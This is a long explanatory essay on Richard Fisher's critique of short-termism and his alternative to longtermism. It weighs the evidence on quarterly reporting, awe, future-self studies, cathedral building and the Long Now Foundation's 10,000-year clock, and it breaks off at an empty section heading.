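# Richard Fisher on Deep Time, Cathedral Thinking and Institutions for the Long Term

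## Fisher's account of short-termism and his alternative to longtermism

Richard Fisher is a British science journalist who writes about how people think about long stretches of time. His main work, *The Long View* (2023), is about short-termism, which means giving near-term results so much weight that long-term interests suffer. Fisher argues that industrial societies have trapped themselves in the present, and that geology, long-lived projects and better institutions can widen their sense of time.

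Fisher studied geology at university. He told Ivan (2023), in *‘We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond’*, that he was drawn to rocks by how much older the Earth is than the people on it. He became a news and features editor at *New Scientist* and later a managing editor at the BBC. In 2019 BBC Future began "Deep Civilisation", a season of articles intended to look past the daily news cycle. Fisher wrote the first essay, in which he called short-termism civilisation's biggest threat, according to the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking. He spent 2019–20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a fellowship for science journalists, published the essay "Humanity is stuck in short-term thinking. Here's how we escape" in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020, and published the book, which has an accompanying newsletter, in March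 2023. On his website Fisher describes himself as a senior editor at the essay magazine *Aeon* and an honorary professor at University College London. Much of his work has therefore been commissioning and editing other writers, whose essays don't necessarily express his opinions.

Deep time is the timescale of Earth's history, measured in millions and billions of years, and by extension the equally long future. Cathedral thinking means starting work that will be finished, or bring benefits, only after one's own death. One of Fisher's examples, from a 2023 interview relayed by the blogger Ottmar Liebert, is Wells Cathedral in England, whose architects began in 1175 knowing they would not see it finished. Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority of our time. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to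 work out how to do the most good.

### How the present crowded out the future

Fisher's diagnosis starts from mental time travel, the psychologists' term for the ability to relive past episodes and imagine future ones. Nearly everyone has this ability, but Fisher (2023), in *Why we’re trapped in short-term thinking and how to take the long view*, describes a man who lost it. Kent Cochrane could not picture the following day after a motorcycle crash injured his brain in 1981. Other people can picture their old age, their hominid ancestors or the end of the universe. If they seldom do so, Fisher reasons, the cause must lie in habit and circumstance.

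These circumstances are partly historical. Fisher told Tsubaki (2020) in *A scientist's opinion* that people in the Middle Ages often saw time as a cycle of seasons and of rulers who rose and fell. The 1700s brought what the historian Lucian Hölscher calls the "discovery of the future". European intellectuals imagined centuries to come, early geologists began to grasp the age of the Earth, and writers set stories in the far future. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* dates the change to the same century and attributes it to technology, which had begun to alter life visibly within a single lifetime.

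This history fits a little awkwardly with cathedral thinking. The architects of Wells Cathedral started work more than five centuries before Europeans, on Hölscher's account, discovered the future. People can evidently build for later generations without expecting them to live differently. The discovery therefore better explains why people began to picture the future in a new way than why they are willing to work for it.

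Fisher says this wider view of time was brief, and that two sets of forces have since narrowed it. He calls the psychological ones "temporal habits". People judge the future by whatever comes most easily to mind, so a cold winter seems to count against global warming. Dramatic events draw attention away from slow ones. Each generation also takes the world it finds as normal. Older drivers remember windscreens covered in dead insects, but children do not, so they notice no loss. Language may add to the effect. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope argue that words such as "far" and "distant" make people care less about the details of later events, and Fisher avoids both words when writing about the future.

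"Temporal stresses" are the cultural and economic pressures that amplify these habits. Fisher's political example is David Stockman, a member of Ronald Reagan's administration, who declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010" when a slow-acting reform of social security came up. A newsroom organised around the past 24 hours will handle climate change badly, whatever an individual editor decides. Targets also distort behaviour. When New York published each doctor's death rates for heart patients, many doctors stopped operating on the sickest. In April 2026 Fisher added a newer worry, paraphrased in Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time*, that AI and the general acceleration of culture may weaken deep thought as disuse weakens a muscle.

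Fisher uses "time-blinkered" to describe the result, a short-termism so familiar that nobody notices it. Its products include the plastic in the oceans, carbon in the atmosphere and nuclear waste in the ground that he calls "malignant heirlooms".

Fisher is encouraged by signs that attitudes to the future vary with upbringing and culture. In 2017 the psychologist Bettina Lamm and her colleagues gave German and Cameroonian children the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. The Cameroonian children, from a farming community, were more likely to wait. The economist Keith Chen found that speakers of languages with a weak future tense, such as Mandarin or German, were 31 per cent more likely to save. Fisher calls the language evidence tentative, since other cultural differences might explain it. Both findings also fall short of his larger hope, because children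 who wait and people who save benefit from it themselves, whereas people who care about those living in 2150 get no such return.

Much of Fisher's explanation of short-termism is too broad to test. When Ivan asked what had changed since the 1990s, Fisher said there was no simple answer and mentioned neoliberal capitalism and new technology as possible causes. His claim about company accounts is narrower, and economists have tested it.

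### Does quarterly reporting cut long-term investment?

Early in the twentieth century, the New York Stock Exchange asked listed companies to update the market every three months, and Fisher writes that 63 per cent had complied by 1931. He argues that the practice has discouraged business leaders from taking a long view ever since, and says studies link it to lower spending on research and development, fewer patents and less hiring.

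The economic theory behind the claim goes back to a 1989 model by Jeremy Stein. Suppose a manager cares about this year's share price, and investors cannot tell spending that will pay off later from spending that never will. A new factory depresses profits for several quarters. Investors may take the poor figures for bad management and sell, so a manager who foresees this does not build the factory. More frequent reports give investors more chances to make this mistake. Investors expect managers to underinvest and price the shares accordingly, yet a manager who invested more would gain nothing by it. Both sides end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. There is also a respectable case that regular reports ought to help long-term projects, because they make it easier for shareholders to supervise managers and cheaper for companies to raise money.

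Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, tested this on American companies between 1950 and 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. The New York exchange had pressed for quarterly reports since the 1920s, but the smaller American Stock Exchange did so only from 1962. Companies therefore switched at different times, often not by choice. The researchers matched each of 545 firms that had to report more often with a firm of similar size and industry that already reported quarterly. They then compared how investment changed in the two groups, using up to five years of data on either side of the switch. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

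Investment in fixed assets fell by 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of total assets relative to the comparison firms, depending on the measure. Capital expenditure averaged 8.6 per cent of assets in the wider sample, so a drop of 1.9 points is about a fifth of that average. The two groups had moved in parallel for the two years before the switch, and the gap lasted for at least five years afterwards.

Lower investment is harmful only if the lost projects were good ones. Frequent reports might have stopped managers from wasting money, an effect that Kraft and colleagues call discipline. If that had been the main cause, the firms should have become more productive. Instead, productivity and sales growth declined, and the cuts came mainly in industries where investments take longest to pay off, which counts against this explanation. Fisher's article uses "discipline" differently, to describe markets punishing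 leaders who take a long view. Kraft and colleagues could not study R&D because more than 80 per cent of the observations lacked figures for it, so their result supports Fisher on factories and equipment but not on R&D, which he mentions first.

Britain later created a natural experiment by requiring companies to issue quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) compared companies that had to start issuing these statements with companies that already did so voluntarily. They found that both the start and the end of the rule had virtually no effect on capital spending, fixed assets, R&D or intangible assets, even when they left out the years of the financial crisis.

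The obvious explanation for the conflicting results is that the British rule required companies only to describe events and their general position in words. The share of firms whose quarterly reports gave both sales and earnings fell from 16 per cent in 2005 to 8 per cent in 2010. Kraft and colleagues argue that such statements do not create the pressure their theory describes, because the short-run profit figure is what misleads investors. Their argument is good but incomplete, since Nallareddy and colleagues also found no effect when they looked separately at firms that did publish figures. The eras also differ, as chief executives now serve shorter terms, shareholders hold shares for less time, and activist funds press companies harder. Kraft and colleagues suspect that these changes would make the damage larger today, but their data end long before the present.

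A laboratory experiment, *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, gives weaker support to the American study's finding. In the experiment, frequent reporting modestly increased short-termism and did not reduce overinvestment. It seems fair to conclude that compulsory quarterly accounts with profit figures can reduce long-term investment. Fisher's claim that they have discouraged long-term thinking ever since they began goes beyond this evidence. Abolishing the requirement does not bring quick relief either. By October 2016, almost two years after Britain dropped its rule, only 45 firms, or 9 per cent of the sample, had stopped reporting more often than twice a year, and these firms were more likely to lose analyst coverage.

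American regulators are now considering a similar step. On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file a half-yearly report in place of quarterly ones, with the same kinds of disclosure (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Investor bodies object that this would widen information gaps (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). They include the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals that also gave financial support to the British study. The campaign Keep It Quarterly says that the SEC received more than 200,000 public comments and that 99 per cent were opposed (*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*, 2026). The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) acknowledges a large number but gives no count. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November 2026,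 when Schrand, Zhu and colleagues argued that it overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms (*How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

### Long-minded, but not a longtermist

Fisher's newsletter, now called *The Long View: A Field Guide*, began as *The Long-termist's Field Guide*, the name under which the Long Now Foundation recommended it. He had used "long-termist" for anyone who looks far ahead, but effective altruists attached the word to a particular philosophy, so he switched to "long-minded". A blog post on his glossary, republished by the Good Men Project, quotes his definition of long-mindedness as learning from history while staying aware of how present actions affect the future. He pairs it with "present-mindedness", deliberate attention to the present when a crisis or pleasure deserves it. He means long-mindedness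 to be a broad category that includes longtermists.

By 2023 Fisher was explicit that he was not a longtermist. He was not a "neartermist" either, the effective altruists' term for people who put present causes first. *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (Fisher, 2023), an essay for *Vox*, sets out the disagreement and discloses that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave two grants that supported his book.

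The longtermist argument rests on three premises: future people matter, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives better or worse. To illustrate the first two, Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) retells a thought experiment in which one person lives every human life in turn, from the first to the last. To that person, a life does not count for less because it comes later, and most of the lives may still lie ahead. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, had the most trouble with the third premise. He doubted whether anyone can do much for people so remote, but his doubt eased when he considered that new technologies may soon bring humanity to a critical juncture. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt write that we could help future people by preventing extinction or a collapse from which civilisation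 could not recover, or by putting a surviving civilisation on a better course. They add that future people, unlike most groups, cannot defend their own interests in politics or markets.

Fisher accepts that future people matter, but he resists adding up well-being across all of time, which in its extreme form sets 100 trillion possible people against the 8 billion now alive. He starts instead with his own family. His daughter Grace, born in 2013, will be 86 in 2100 if she lives that long, and her grandchildren might see the century after. He then draws on Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. On this view, we have duties to later generations because we stand in a line with them and have inherited from earlier ones. He likes an example that the researcher Cecil Abungu collected from the history of the Meru people of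 Kenya. Young Meru men who raided a neighbouring community's cattle left some animals behind so that the next generation could also go raiding and win the same status.

Part of the appeal is motivational. In an article for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity, Fisher writes that once people consider their chain of ancestry in both directions, future generations "cease to be strangers". But longtermists talk this way too. The philosopher Toby Ord writes of ten thousand generations who each improved a little on their inheritance and passed it on. Fisher himself calls longtermism a modern variant of the old duty to posterity. His criticism also applies mainly to the strong form of longtermism, which makes the far future the overriding priority. Barrett and Schmidt claim only that the far future is among the key priorities, and a follower of Burke could agree.

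The deeper disagreement is over what to do when claims conflict. A longtermist can object that ties of kinship give no way to weigh them. Suppose a government can afford either flood defences for its citizens' grandchildren or research that slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe in five hundred years. Affection for one's descendants is a reason to do both. It also favours one's own descendants over other people's, and it fades after a few generations. And if duties arise from relationships, it is unclear what would be wrong with a future in which nobody is born. A longtermist can answer each of these questions by counting lives, though some of the answers are hard to accept.

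Fisher acknowledges this gap. During his fellowship he told Knight Science Journalism, the MIT programme that hosted him, that "we haven't worked out how much sacrifice" to bear for future generations, and he told Tsubaki that he was still wrestling with how far we are responsible for malignant heirlooms. His later writing suggests a reply. Burke's partnership covers a whole society, not only a family, and if each generation provides for the next, people in the distant future benefit too. The duty also calls for what he terms "temporal virtues", among them benevolence, temperance and humility, though he says he is not qualified to work out how these fit with longtermism. He also denies that the conflict is as common as the objection assumes, since concern for the future often enriches the present. Longtermists similarly point out that the living would be the first to suffer if the world ended.

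Fisher's most useful answer is that the greatest legacy we can leave is choice, meaning the ability of later people to decide their own path within a sustainable world. People a century ago could not have foreseen our needs and values, and we are no better placed to foresee those of our successors. By this principle, preventing irreversible harms comes first, because they remove options permanently. Extinction removes all of them, so Fisher and the longtermists should agree on that point. They are more likely to disagree about Barrett and Schmidt's second kind of help. Fisher is wary of anyone who plans a utopia or tries to steer the future, while a longtermist may think that some futures are so much better than others that steering is a duty. The principle does not determine how much people alive now should give up to keep an option open for later people, and Fisher, who wants the long view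 to be plural and democratic, does not propose a figure.

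## What contemplating deep time is supposed to do for people

Fisher thinks geology can help people care about times they will never see. One of his examples is Siccar Point, a rocky headland on the Scottish coast. The geologist James Hutton went there by boat in 1788 with John Playfair, who later described the dizziness of "looking so far into the abyss of time". Fisher retraces Hutton's steps in the first of three short BBC films about deep time, according to his website.

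### How Hutton read the rocks

Siccar Point has two sets of rocks. The lower ones are dark grey and stand almost upright, like books on a shelf. Red sandstone lies on top of them in nearly flat layers. Geologists call this kind of junction an unconformity, an ancient land surface that marks a gap in the normal sequence of rocks. The gap here is 65 million years, according to the Edinburgh Geological Society's *Hutton’s Unconformity at Siccar Point*.

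A visitor can work out the order of events without knowing any dates. The grey rocks formed in an ocean, where sand and mud settle in flat layers, so they must have been level at first. Movements of the Earth's crust then folded them, turned them on end and raised them above the sea. The junction cuts straight across the upright layers, so erosion must have worn them down after the folding. The red sand then settled over their worn edges, on dry land. Finally, that sand had to harden into rock, and erosion had to expose the junction.

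These steps are slow. If the weather strips a tenth of a millimetre from a land surface each year, removing a kilometre of rock takes ten million years. The sand in both sets of rocks also came from older mountains, which had to rise and wear away first. Hutton could not say how many years any of this took, but he argued that the processes visible today had been running for far longer than Christian doctrine allowed. He thought the Earth was so old that people could hardly imagine its age, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Deep Time*.

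### Windows, giants and generations

Fisher calls a place like Siccar Point a temporal window, something we can observe now that gives a view into deep time. Rock works well as a window because it puts distant moments side by side. The geologist Marcia Bjornerud describes the Earth as having "wrinkled" time in its strata (Bjornerud, in *Wrinkled Time*). Starlight is another window, since it left its source long ago. Fisher borrows Bjornerud's word "timefulness" for this awareness of deep time.

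In *How to do mental time travel*, a guide for the magazine *Psyche*, Fisher recommends spending a short while each week at such a window. City dwellers can do this too. Fisher had often walked past the burial mounds in London's Richmond Park, some more than 4,000 years old, before a friend pointed them out. The exercise can also be about the future. The academic David Farrier told Fisher how he had looked up at Shanghai's skyscrapers and imagined which of their materials would survive for millions of years.

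People at a temporal window may feel the temporal sublime, a mix of awe and unease at a span of time too long to grasp. Edmund Burke, whose partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn Fisher admires, also wrote a famous account of the sublime, but he was thinking of mountains, oceans and storms. In an interview for Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of The Sublime can Connect us to Deep Time*, Fisher pointed out that Burke knew nothing of other galaxies and that scientists keep finding new sources of the sublime, such as the microbes studied by the biologist Karen Lloyd, which may lie dormant in the Earth's crust for thousands or even millions of years. He also complained that tourism has "Disney-fied" nature, so that a mountain with a cable car and a café at the top no longer frightens people.

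Fisher's book also uses a thought experiment that the scientist Karl Ernst von Baer devised in the 1860s. Von Baer imagined a Minute Man, whose whole life lasts about forty minutes, and a Millennium Man, who lives for millions of years. Thirty-six of the Minute Man's lives would fit into a day, so he might well die believing that the sun never moves. To the Millennium Man, mountains would rise and fall like waves, and a human life would be over before he noticed it. What seems permanent therefore depends on how fast the observer lives. According to Neuroscience Of, Fisher observes that slow-motion cameras have given us the Minute Man's view, but we can only model the Millennium Man's.

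For shorter spans, Fisher counts in generations. Someone born in the 1980s is about seven generations from Charles Dickens and seventeen from William Shakespeare. The same method brings the future closer, as with his daughter and the year 2100. In another of his BBC films, an animation, he points out that millions of people who will live in the next century are already alive. Counting generations works for centuries but not for deep time, because nobody can feel related to all of the more than two million human generations that would fit in the gap at Siccar Point.

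The *Psyche* guide adds exercises on this smaller scale. Readers can put milestones in a long-term diary, as Fisher has done with his retirement in 2046. They can ask an imagined future self questions, such as which actions that person regrets. In an exercise from the Long Time Project, a group that promotes longer-term thinking, readers picture a child they know at a ninetieth birthday party, raising a glass to thank them for something they did.

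### Does awe make people more generous?

Fisher hopes that awe and a sense of perspective will make people feel connected to other generations, and that this connection will lead them to make better choices now. Psychologists have studied some of these steps separately. Fisher relies on research that links awe to altruism and to a feeling of connection with others.

*Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (Piff, Dietze and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies with 2,078 participants. The first was a nationally representative survey of 1,519 Americans, who rated their tendency to feel awe and other positive emotions. Each then received ten raffle tickets and decided how many to give to a stranger who had none. People more prone to awe gave more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so awe accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in giving. Compassion and contentment predicted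 giving about as well. When the researchers controlled for the other emotions, awe still predicted giving if the raffle prize was $500, but not reliably if it was $10.

Generous people may be more prone to awe, so the team also ran experiments. In one, 75 people each wrote about a natural scene that had awed them, a moment of pride or something ordinary. They then said how likely they were to do things like keep the extra change a café had given them by mistake. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant more ethical choices, the awe group averaged 4.24 and each of the other groups 3.60, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. In another experiment, standing in a grove of towering trees made people more helpful.

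Other researchers have found similar effects. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior*, combined 221 studies and found an average correlation of 0.37, three times the figure in the American survey. *Awe Sparks Prosociality in Children* describes two preregistered experiments with 159 and 353 children aged 8 to 13. Children who watched an awe-inspiring film clip were more likely to put effort into helping people outside their own group, or to give them what they had earned.

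Awe seems to make people somewhat more generous, but the people who benefited in these studies were alive at the time, and the sources of awe were mostly large or beautiful, not old. An earlier experiment that Piff and colleagues describe comes closer to Fisher's idea. People who stood beside a full-sized replica of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* skeleton were more inclined to define themselves as members of broad human groups. But a dinosaur is enormous as well as ancient, so the result can't separate awe at time from awe at size. Lin and colleagues also found that pleasant awe had the stronger link with generosity, which is a difficulty for anyone who values the temporal sublime for its unease.

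Contemplating deep time could also have the opposite effect. Someone who learns that mountain ranges come and go may decide that a flood wall is not worth building. Fisher has called this attitude "resigned nihilism". He concedes that it can be "discombobulating" to think of one's life as a flash of sunlight on a lake, but says he comes away feeling lucky to be alive and part of a vast chain of people and organisms. Another visitor to the same cliff might feel only futility.

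A better reply, from geology, is that a short life can have very long effects. The introduction to *Dangers of Deep Time*, a 2023 University of Oslo discussion, lists as one benefit of the perspective that it acknowledges human impacts may last millions of years. The nihilist assumes that anything brief must be trivial, but the extinction of a species is a counterexample. This answers the nihilist's argument but may not change how the nihilist feels. Fisher's guide includes a questionnaire that identifies "present-fatalistic" people, who tend to agree that it doesn't matter what they do. Contemplating deep time might well discourage them further, and an average across a whole sample would not show it.

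### Does feeling close to other generations change behaviour?

Fisher suggests that readers ask how their grandparents' generation made their present way of life possible. He says researchers believe this can make people more benevolent towards their descendants. The psychologists Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin tested the idea in five online experiments with more than 1,500 Americans. Some participants wrote about the sacrifices of past generations, while others wrote about past fashions or music.

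In the first experiment, with 200 people, those who wrote about sacrifice felt more grateful to past generations and more obliged to future ones, but did not rate environmental problems as any more important. In a later experiment, those who wrote about sacrifice were not significantly more willing to give money or pay more tax for the environment (*Thinking about past generations could help us tackle climate change*, BPS Research Digest, 2019). When the researchers asked specifically about sacrifices in the Second World War, even the sense of obligation did not rise significantly, and participants rated their own generation as less worthy.

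Watkins described the effects on gratitude and obligation as "big and robust", but the effect on willingness to make sacrifices as very small and somewhat inconsistent (Dolan (2020), in *Reflecting on past generations’ sacrifices doesn’t appear to make people more willing*). The abstract of *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation* also states that the sense of obligation did not substantially affect people's environmental attitudes or motivation. Fisher reports the warmer feelings correctly but leaves out this result, which matters more for his argument because these people felt the tie with other generations that he hopes for, and it made almost no difference to what they would give up.

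He has better support from an experiment that used a story about a young woman in 2105. In Fisher's account, one group received data about the effects of climate change. A second group received the same data along with the woman's story, in which she was sunburnt and had an itchy rash from swimming in a polluted sea. The second group was more likely to pick up environmental brochures on the way out. Pahl and Bauer (2013), in *Overcoming the Distance*, attribute the effect to taking the woman's perspective. People who did so also expressed stronger intentions to act and spent longer with the information than two control groups did.

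This experiment concerned a person who does not yet exist and measured behaviour as well as feelings, but taking a free brochure commits nobody to anything. Researchers also cannot count on making the future feel closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail*, tried to make climate change feel less remote by presenting it as closer in time and as affecting people like the participants, but the results were inconsistent.

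Grammar might also affect how close the future feels. A German speaker can say the equivalent of "tomorrow, it rains", whereas English speakers usually say "it will rain". Keith Chen found a link between such grammar and saving, but it is hard to interpret because related languages tend to go with related cultures, so they are not independent evidence. When Chen and others later reanalysed the link to allow for this, it became weaker.

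Fisher also told Ivan about a study in Merano, an Italian city where German- and Italian-speaking families live in similar economic circumstances. The German-speaking children were more likely to wait for a larger reward. This comparison removes many of the differences between countries, but the two groups of parents may still bring up their children differently. Fisher was as cautious about this study as about Chen's.

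### From aged faces to real savings

Fisher's guide also cites research by the psychologist Hal Hershfield, who found that people put more aside for retirement after seeing their own faces made to look older. The theory comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared our future selves to future generations because neither can vote or defend themselves against what we do now. If a picture can make people's future selves seem less like strangers, perhaps a vivid story can do the same for someone born in 2100. However, people who save for retirement benefit from it themselves, as do those who wait in the marshmallow test.

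*Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) reported four small studies. In the first, 50 students wore virtual-reality headsets and looked into a virtual mirror that showed either their present face or an aged one. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among four uses. Those who saw an aged face put an average of $172 into a retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

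The second study had only 21 participants, and its result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It included a task with real payments, whereas the other three studies used hypothetical money. In the third, 42 students chose how much of their pay to save while looking at their present or aged face on a screen. The face smiled or frowned according to their choice, so they may simply have been trying to make it smile. The last study removed the expressions and recruited 40 adults online. Those who saw an aged face chose to save 6.2 per cent of their pay, compared with 4.4 per cent for the others. They also reported feeling closer to their future selves, although this difference just missed significance.

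Hershfield and colleagues called their results preliminary, and the Money and Pensions Service notes in *Increasing saving with future self computer aged photos* that the samples were very small. In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) report a much larger test with real accounts. It included all 48,853 customers of a Mexican pension fund who used a particular savings app. In August 2018, the researchers invited a randomly chosen half to take a selfie and see it aged by about twenty years. The other half received ordinary reminders to save.

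Of the people who received invitations, 28 per cent took a selfie. Of everyone invited, 1.7 per cent made a one-off contribution, compared with 1.5 per cent of the others, which is about one extra contributor for every 430 people invited. The researchers had not listed one-off contributions as a separate outcome before the study began. They found no significant effect on the two main outcomes they had listed, which were signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution at all.

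Hershfield and his colleagues on the Mexican trial make a fair case that small effects can be worthwhile. If all 2.2 million users of the app received the invitation and responded the same way, 4,400 more people would contribute, at very little cost. Savings add up person by person, but climate policy mostly does not, because a parliament either passes a carbon tax or rejects it, and slightly warmer feelings among voters may change nothing. BPS Research Digest notes that the people whose decisions matter most may also have strong opposing interests.

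It is also unclear how long these effects last. Participants in the 2011 studies made their choices while looking at the aged face or shortly afterwards, and Hershfield and colleagues think such images would be most useful at the moment of decision. An hour at Siccar Point may therefore have little effect on a budget vote several days later. Fisher recommends a weekly habit, which might produce a more lasting change, but testing that would require a much longer experiment.

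Rules can work without any such habit. When employers enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them opt out, many more of them save, and they don't have to imagine being old to do it. Fisher could fairly reply that whoever wrote the rule first had to care about other people's old age.

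## Cathedrals, the 10,000-year clock and nuclear waste markers

Because feelings fade, Fisher also looks to projects that outlast the people who start them. Some depend on a durable object, such as a stone monument, which can survive centuries of neglect. Others depend on a practice that each generation repeats, such as rebuilding a shrine. Unlike an object, a practice can adapt when circumstances change, but it needs people willing to keep it up.

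### Did cathedral builders plan for centuries?

At a literary festival in Guernsey, Fisher called on businesses and governments to adopt "cathedral thinking", Bailiwick Express reported. Others use the phrase in the same way. In *Cathedral Thinking*, the engineer Larry Morgan writes that the phrase has circulated more in "the marketplace" than in churches. Days after the Notre-Dame fire in 2019, Greta Thunberg urged the European Parliament to apply cathedral thinking to climate change, according to Sansom (2020) in *Radio 4*.

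The usual argument infers the builders' intentions from how long cathedrals took to build, but a long building time does not prove that anyone planned one. The blogger heffernanm, in *CATHEDRAL PROJECTS*, notes that Notre-Dame took 97 years, or about three medieval lifetimes, and infers that the people who began it knew they would not see it finished. Fisher says the same of the architects who began Wells in 1175. But a bishop who hoped to finish in thirty years and ran out of money would have left a similar record.

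The dates suggest that patrons wanted results quickly. At Salisbury, work on the new cathedral began in 1220 with the ceremonial laying of five foundation stones (Travels Through Time's *Heaven on Earth*). The clergy dedicated the altars at the east end in 1225, so they had somewhere to worship after five years (Aslet and Goodall, *The History of Salisbury Cathedral*). The main building was ready for consecration in 1258, although the spire came in the next century. At Chartres, a fire destroyed most of the old cathedral in 1194. By 1220 a chronicler was comparing the new vaults to a tortoise's shell, so a young mason who joined the work at the start could have lived to see them.

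Builders also changed their plans as they went. At Wells, they raised the central tower in the early 1300s, and its weight began to crack the structure below. In 1338 masons started adding the huge scissor-shaped arches that now look like part of the original design. Builders elsewhere put up crossing towers that failed, and their successors often repeated the mistake.

Money, materials and war explain many of the delays. RealClearReligion's *Cathedral Thinking* (2026) mentions wartime years in which progress stalled. At Cologne, work stopped in the sixteenth century and did not properly resume until 1842. The Critic's *A window into the medieval mind* retells a story about Walkelin, the Norman bishop of Winchester, who needed timber. William the Conqueror offered him as many trees as his carpenters could cut in three days, and Walkelin sent the whole town and stripped the wood bare. The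 story may be false, since cathedral scribes were unreliable, but it describes a bishop who wanted to build quickly.

Fisher's example still holds in a weaker form, because medieval patrons were willing to start cathedrals that other people might have to finish. But they also gained prestige, a working altar and, as they believed, credit in the afterlife. Supporting a policy whose benefits all arrive in 2150 takes more patience.

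### The clock in the mountain

The Long Now Foundation's clock is a better example of deliberate planning for the distant future. Danny Hillis, who had built some of the world's fastest computers, conceived the clock as a very slow computer. He felt that the future had been shrinking by a year every year of his life, because nobody thought past 2000. The clock is meant to run for 10,000 years, roughly the age of settled civilisation, and its main purpose is to make people imagine a future that long.

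The 10,000-year clock is a mechanical clock in a shaft 500 feet (about 150 metres) high, inside a mountain in West Texas. Sunlight warms the air in a sealed chamber by day, and the air cools at night. As the air expands and contracts, it moves a graphite cylinder that helps to wind a heavy weight, which drives the pendulum. According to the Long Now Foundation's website, this could continue for 500 years without human help, whereas *Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) gives a design target of up to 10,000 years.

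The pendulum completes a cycle every ten seconds, and the clock counts time in five-minute ticks of thirty cycles each. The designers allow the pendulum an error of up to 0.8 seconds a day, or 292 seconds a year, which is almost one tick. If the clock drifted by that much in the same direction every year, it would be about 34 days off after 10,000 years.

The sun corrects this drift. At solar noon, when the sun is at its highest, a beam of light heats a chamber of air and the change in pressure drives a piston. If solar noon comes earlier or later than noon on the clock, the piston corrects the time by one tick, or five minutes. It can do this only once a day, so an error of one hour takes twelve sunny days to remove. If the clock were more than twelve hours wrong, it would settle on the wrong noon and its calendar would gain or lose a day. Twelve hours is 144 ticks, so at a drift of one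 tick a year the clock could recover from more than a century of overcast skies.

Because of the Earth's tilt and elliptical orbit, solar noon falls up to about a quarter of an hour before or after noon on an ordinary clock, depending on the season. A specially shaped metal cam stores these differences for the next 10,000 years. The designers also had to allow for the slowing of the Earth's rotation, which lengthens the day by about 1.8 milliseconds a century. Over 10,000 years the average day would be 0.09 seconds longer than today's, and over 3.65 million days the extra time would add up to about 3.8 days. An error of that size would put the Moon visibly in the wrong place on the clock's astronomical display.

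The clock keeps time without human help, but its dials show the date of the last visit until someone winds them forward. Hillis hopes this design will make visitors feel part of a continuous line. Visitors can also wind the chimes, whose ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 different orders, enough for a new one each day for about 9,900 years.

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided the mountain and paid for the full-scale clock. Fortune (2018) put the cost at $42 million, while Create's *Constructing the Clock of the Long Now* (May 2026) cites *WIRED*'s figure of $57 million. In February 2024, Hillis wrote in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* that nobody yet knew the final cost, and that hollowing out the mountain had cost more than the clock. The bells first rang in 2022. Hillis expected the clock to be fully operational within a few years. Engineers were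 still building it in 2026.

Fisher's direct connection with the clock is that he edited "How to build something that lasts 10,000 years", a BBC Future essay by Alexander Rose, who was then the foundation's director and managed the clock project (Long Now Foundation). Rose's main lesson in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* (2019) is that building the machine is the easy part. Clay pots have lasted 10,000 years, but no organisation has. The Catholic Church is almost 2,000 years old and the oldest universities about 1,000.

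The foundation's design rules follow from this view that people are the real danger. Future caretakers should be able to understand the clock by looking at it and maintain it with Bronze Age technology. The builders should use nothing that would tempt thieves, because people break up valuable things for their parts. A remote site also helps protect the clock, but makes it harder to attract visitors.

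Rose looked at the oldest surviving organisations. He estimates that about a third of the companies more than 500 or 1,000 years old have some connection with wine, beer or sake. This is suggestive, but a list of survivors can't show why they survived, because thousands of breweries that closed may have been run the same way. Rose also thinks an organisation is most at risk one generation after its founding, when it is no longer new and not yet old enough for people to value its age. The foundation is reaching that stage now.

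Critics ask why anyone should spend tens of millions of dollars on a clock when children are hungry. Rose replies that it costs about as much as a Hollywood film, and that it will be worth the money if it inspires even a few people to take on long projects. He regards feeding people and dealing with climate change as jobs for governments, which would never fund anything so strange. The comparison with a film shows that rich societies waste money on worse things, but the money spent on the clock might still have done more good elsewhere.

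Hillis answers that people who hear about the clock begin to take 10,000 years seriously. He may be right, but his evidence comes from conversations, and Rose admits that the foundation's influence is hard to measure. Hillis also concedes that much of the benefit comes from hearing the story, which Neal Stephenson put into a best-selling novel before the clock existed. He thinks a real clock gives the story more weight. That extra weight has to justify the $57 million, and nobody has measured it.

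### Practices that each generation renews

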